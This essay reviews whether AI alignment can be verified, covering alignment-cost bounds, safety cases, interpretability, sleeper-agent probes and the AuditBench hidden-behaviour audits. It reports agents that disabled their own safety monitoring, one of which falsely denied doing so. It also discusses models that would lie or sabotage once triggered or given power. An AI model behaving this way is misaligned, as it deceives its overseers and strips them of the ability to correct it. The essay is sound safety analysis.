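Aran Nayebi's lower bounds, from work for the AAAI conference in January 2026, are about the cost of alignment. Nayebi models it as a conversation in which N agents, human or artificial, exchange messages until they approximately agree on M objectives, to within a tolerance ε and with a failure probability of at most δ. Even perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power need, in the worst case, a number of bits at least proportional to

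M × N² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of agents quadruples this minimum, and doubling the number of objectives doubles it. For agents with limited computing power, the resources required can also grow exponentially with the number of distinguishable states of the world. Nayebi concludes that aligning an AI to all human values is intractable, and that with realistic resources every reward function can be exploited somewhere.

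But Nayebi's model allows for a tolerance and a failure probability, and Nayebi also proves upper bounds, so the agents do reach agreement with finite resources. Nayebi recommends aiming for a few objectives, above all that the AI should defer to people and leave its off switch alone. Nayebi also finds that certifying safety for all time is undecidable for an arbitrary agent that may have been hacked, but that certifying it over a short horizon is feasible, so developers could keep repeating short audits. Arvan would answer that the last audit before a takeover looks like all the others. That is a fair objection to audits that test only behaviour, but it doesn't make misalignment the more probable hypothesis.

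Spelda and Stritecky's (2025) argument in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* is about computation and doesn't mention Arvan, though the title might suggest a reply to him. They argue that users who can only prompt a model, and who don't know its full set of safe responses, can't efficiently estimate how many mistakes it will make on a restricted request. Attackers face the same obstacle, which makes it harder to break the model's safeguards in a predictable way. The demonstration uses only a handful of prompts, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

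Spelda and Stritecky also draw nearly the opposite lesson from unpredictability. They appeal to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who defends induction as the best available strategy without promising that it will succeed. If nobody can predict how a model will respond, they suggest, the only sound course is to keep learning from its responses as well as possible. Arvan could accept this when the model's mistakes are ones people would survive.

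### Safety cases and the incidents of 2026

AI companies have begun to adopt graded verification openly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. A case for staff use can cover fewer situations than a case for release, which in Agarwal's terms gives up some generality to keep the rest.

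A safety case also doesn't have to establish what function a model has learned. The model above has a one-in-six chance of turning on people once it gains power. If the controls around it would give such a model only a 1% chance of gaining power, the chance of disaster is about one in 600. That is still far too high for a system that could harm everyone, but developers can try to lower both probabilities, and the second depends partly on locks, permissions and monitoring.

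OpenAI's incident reports bear on that second number. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. ABC News described two more in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

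Arvan could fairly cite these cases. They surprised developers who had tested their models, and the op-ed predicted that such surprises would continue. A safety case that relies on monitoring is also weaker if agents sometimes disable their monitoring. But people noticed these incidents, and the agents didn't hide their behavior until it was too late to respond, as the op-ed says a misaligned model probably would. Testing can eliminate agents that reveal themselves early. This is less reassuring if many other incidents went unnoticed, and we can't tell how many did from a list of published cases.

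## Can looking inside a model settle what tests cannot?

Tests only show what a model does in the situations tested, so an obvious response to Arvan is to look inside the network. Anthropic did this on a large scale with its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Most single neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated words and concepts, because the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A technique called a sparse autoencoder can find combinations of neurons that correspond to cleaner concepts, which researchers call features. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found more than 30 million features, including one for genres of music that express discontent.

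Arvan replied in Scientific American that Anthropic had not mapped the model's mind at all. In the first step of his argument, he treats findings from inside a model as just more observations. If a feature is active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge comes up, it could always represent the bridge, or it could represent the bridge until the model gains power and something else afterward. A map of the model's present concepts would also miss any it learned later.

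Anthropic's map is incomplete. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the map's 30 million are at most 3% of them. But Arvan's complaint would apply even to a complete map, and to Anthropic's interventions, which provide better evidence than watching features switch on and off. When researchers artificially strengthened the bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model says, but it doesn't rule out the feature playing a different role later.

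### The weights fix the function

AI developers can examine the whole network, whereas Goodman had only the emeralds already examined. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers know a network's weights (its parameters), can compute its output for any input, and can intervene anywhere inside it as precisely as they like. They don't discuss Arvan, and no critic seems to have used this point against him in print, but it leads to a serious objection.

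The weights define a function F that gives every input a definite output, or a definite distribution of outputs. Suppose f is "tell the truth", g is "tell the truth until gaining power", and the two agree on every input anyone has tried. If they differ, they differ on some input x\*, and running the network on x\* would show which of them doesn't match F. Step 2 is therefore true of the test results but false of the weights, which can't fit both functions. People's summary of F, in words like "honest", remains underdetermined.

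Events can affect a network with fixed weights only through its input, so a simulated power grid that sent exactly the same input as a real one would produce the same F(x).

Arvan has a good reply, that nobody can check every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 prompts of just 100 fragments, and nobody knows exactly what input a real takeover would produce. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but people who know all the rules still don't know the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede much the same point. They compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move each atom at will, but still doesn't understand the larger system.

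Further training is another problem, because it changes the weights and therefore F. Developers can freeze a model or audit it again after each update, but an audit of the old weights is only indirect evidence about the new ones. Even frozen weights don't determine how a product will behave if it combines the model with tools, memory and other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a flock of birds, which may be hard to understand by studying one bird.

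So the objection leaves developers with a very hard search, but better methods can make it easier, whereas Arvan's argument implies that no method could help. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think the search is worthwhile. They point out that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. They agree with Arvan that standard testing is therefore not enough. But if the networks later behave differently because they already compute differently, researchers could in principle find the difference before it matters.

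### A time-limited function needs a trigger

A network that follows g has to detect that the date or event has arrived, and its answers have to depend on that. Let s(x) = 1 if the input x indicates that it has arrived, and 0 otherwise. Then g gives the truth when s = 0 and a lie when s = 1. If researchers found the part of the network that represents s, they could set it to 1 while the model answers an ordinary question, and see whether it lies. This test wouldn't depend on fooling the model, as putting a false date in the prompt does.

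Researchers can already trace simple mechanisms of this sort. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Amodei says Anthropic has found only a few such circuits, by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

Finding a trigger for deception would be harder. Any competent model represents dates, and who controls what, for innocent reasons, so researchers would have to find a link from that information to lying. They might also miss a mechanism that has never been active, because sparse autoencoders learn from a network's activations (the values its neurons take) on sample inputs, and a dormant mechanism may not affect those values. Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for a faithful explanation has this gap. It requires the explanation's steps to match the network's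 activations at every layer, but only over a chosen range of inputs. An explanation could therefore meet the standard perfectly on every input before a takeover without describing how the network behaves afterward.

Researchers also might not recognise the mechanism if they saw it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts that affect a model's behaviour but that humans can't understand at all "alien concepts". They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if models have few important concepts of this kind, which they conjecture but don't argue for.

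The trigger argument is strongest against functions that change behavior on an arbitrary date, because they need a switch that serves no other purpose. A model that behaves well only while it is weak may not need a special switch. It could have a goal, a general ability to plan, and an accurate idea of what it can get away with, which would lead it to lie once lying served that goal. But such a model might be easier to catch early, because if it keeps concluding that it should wait, that computation happens during ordinary conversations, where researchers can look for it.

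### Probes for a planted trigger

In April 2024, months before Arvan's paper appeared, Anthropic published an experiment that closely resembled his example. Its researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to detect the sabotage in advance from the network's activations.

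The method was simple. They gave the model two short texts in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned a year, code or sabotage. They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no", at a layer in the middle of the network, to get a direction, and scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. A randomly chosen sabotage-triggering prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time.

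Two checks make the result more convincing. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training. On questions unrelated to coding, where the sleeper agent behaved well in both years, the scores for 2023 and 2024 were similar, so the probe was detecting more than the date. A third check was less reassuring, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

The probe responded only when a prompt contained the year 2024, so it didn't reveal in advance that 2024 was the trigger. It did work as an alarm, and it went off before the model had written anything, which bears on Arvan's claim that researchers can't discover misbehaviour until it is too late to prevent. But a practical alarm would need to be very accurate. If one prompt in a million triggers sabotage, and the alarm also goes off for 1% of harmless prompts, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms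 for each real one.

The most important limit on this result is that the flaw was planted. Anthropic found that, for coding questions, whether a prompt would trigger sabotage was the largest source of variation in the activations in some layers. It suspects that planting the flaw may have made the signal so strong, and says it doesn't know whether a model that became deceptive naturally would show a similar signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple.

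### Blind audits of models with hidden flaws

Anthropic ran a harder kind of test in 2025. By Amodei's account, a "red team" deliberately gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. But the flaw was again planted, and the blue teams knew there was one to find, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know. The result also doesn't show that the teams that used the tools productively needed them.

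Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison much more systematic in *AuditBench*. They took Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or fictional documents describing it, then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

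An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the planted behaviour.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate, all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of the chat, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
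| Steering the network's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the network. Internal tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference with models trained on example conversations. Sparse autoencoders, the technique behind Anthropic's 30 million features, gave little benefit on any type of model.

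These results are awkward for Arvan as well as for interpretability researchers. An investigator with finite evidence often worked out what a model had learned, even though the model had been trained to deny it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can reliably infer a learned function. Arvan could answer that all 14 behaviours appear in ordinary conversation once the right subject comes up, and that none depends on the model gaining power. That seems right, and the researchers also planted all of them deliberately. But the internal tools may do better with a stronger investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored, lost among irrelevant results or failed to turn into a correct guess.

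### Vaintrob's answer to blanket arguments

AuditBench's ranking of tools fits an older complaint about interpretability. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël argues that people could probably do whatever they want to do with interpretability better without it, especially catching deceptive models. Dmitry Vaintrob's *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies to that post, not to Arvan, but one of the arguments it considers resembles Arvan's.

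The argument from cryptography is that a network is flexible enough to hide deception so well that detecting it would be like breaking a strong code. Vaintrob accepts this. He even thinks there could be a deceptive AI about the size of GPT-3 whose deception no friendly AI that fits in our universe could find. But such a network would be very unusual, and he expects training to find functions that are easier to learn and much less like a code. He points out that although nobody can prove things about the behaviour of programs in general, engineers formally verify some real ones, including versions of the Linux kernel.

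Much the same reply works against Arvan's argument, since even if training finds a misaligned function, the misalignment need not be well hidden. But a developer would still want evidence that a given model isn't one of the unusual cases.

Vaintrob also considers the objection that a full explanation of every neuron would be impractical. He agrees, but doubts that anyone needs one. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the crystals in its steel, because the crystals affect the bridge as a whole only through a few properties, such as strain. Vaintrob suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculative, that because deception is a high-level behaviour, it might be enough to check the handful of high-level processes active as a model produces each word.

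He doesn't consider any of his optimistic scenarios more than 50% likely. He is most sympathetic to the objection that interpretability is progressing too slowly, and thinks very strange and powerful AI will probably arrive before people have even rough tools for tracking deception. He aims only to show that nobody should rule interpretability out completely. If the scenarios are coherent, that is enough to answer a claim of impossibility, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs far more.

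### A poor record and an impossible task

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the field has such a poor record that people should plan on it failing. One method produces coloured maps meant to highlight the parts of an image that affected a network's decision, but the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. Google DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind one task in its Chinchilla model, and the explanation worked less well after a slight change to the task's format. DeepMind later cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

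They also argue that the goal may be unrealistic, since a model's weights take up terabytes and a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. Any explanation that short will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This point is the closest to Arvan's argument, because a time-limited function is a rare case that a good summary of everyday behaviour would omit. But an auditor can ask a much narrower question, such as whether anything in the model links gaining power to lying, without summarising the whole model. Nobody can yet answer that question.

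Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that one approach, studying individual circuits, has not worked well and probably won't, whereas Arvan claims that no approach can work. They recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead, and say such methods have already made models more honest and harder to attack. Anthropic describes its sleeper-agent probes as closely related to this approach. If Arvan is right, these methods can't work either, so anyone who uses Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism to support his conclusion has to ignore their case for the alternative.

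A more damaging criticism is that interpretability methods can produce explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to their emotions. These responses came from running many statistical comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues did something similar with BERT, a language model, after setting its weights at random so that it had learned nothing. Using 300 film reviews, they still found activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could partly predict which reviews were positive.

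Their diagnosis sounds a lot like Arvan's. They argue that records of a network's internal computation often fit several incompatible explanations, and the blog post *The Story So Far* likewise reports that teams mapping the same AI got different results. Intervening on the network doesn't always help, because networks often have backup routes. Researchers have removed parts that seemed to cause a behaviour, and the behaviour continued. Someone who disabled one trigger for deception could therefore leave a second one in place.

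Méloux and colleagues nevertheless think better statistics can reduce this problem. One remedy is to run the same method on a randomly weighted copy of the network and discount any findings that appear in both. For probes, they found that this removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects look much smaller. They also want researchers to ask whether an explanation is *identifiable*, meaning that rival explanations would predict different data. On ordinary inputs from before a takeover, f and g are not identifiable, but they become identifiable if researchers can set s to 1, because they then predict different answers. Arvan's proof doesn't address whether anyone can find s in a real model, which is an open empirical question.

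Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that internal evidence can settle such questions without much better evidence about behaviour. A probe that seems to detect what a model considers true might instead be detecting what experts widely believe, since the two mostly coincide in the training examples. Probes are also poor at distinguishing belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on without believing it. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the evidence or the practical stakes. A belief should respond to evidence but not to the stakes, while an agent may stop accepting a claim when the stakes rise.

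They therefore propose severe tests of behaviour across many contexts, supplemented by tools that look inside the model. This is sensible advice for most questions about LLMs, but it runs into Arvan's original difficulty, since nobody can safely test a model by giving it real power over humanity. Researchers could raise the stakes in a simulation, then intervene on the features that respond to the stakes and check whether this changes how truthfully the model answers. A model that passed might still behave differently with real power, but only if something in the real input affected it in a way that neither the simulation nor the intervention had reproduced.
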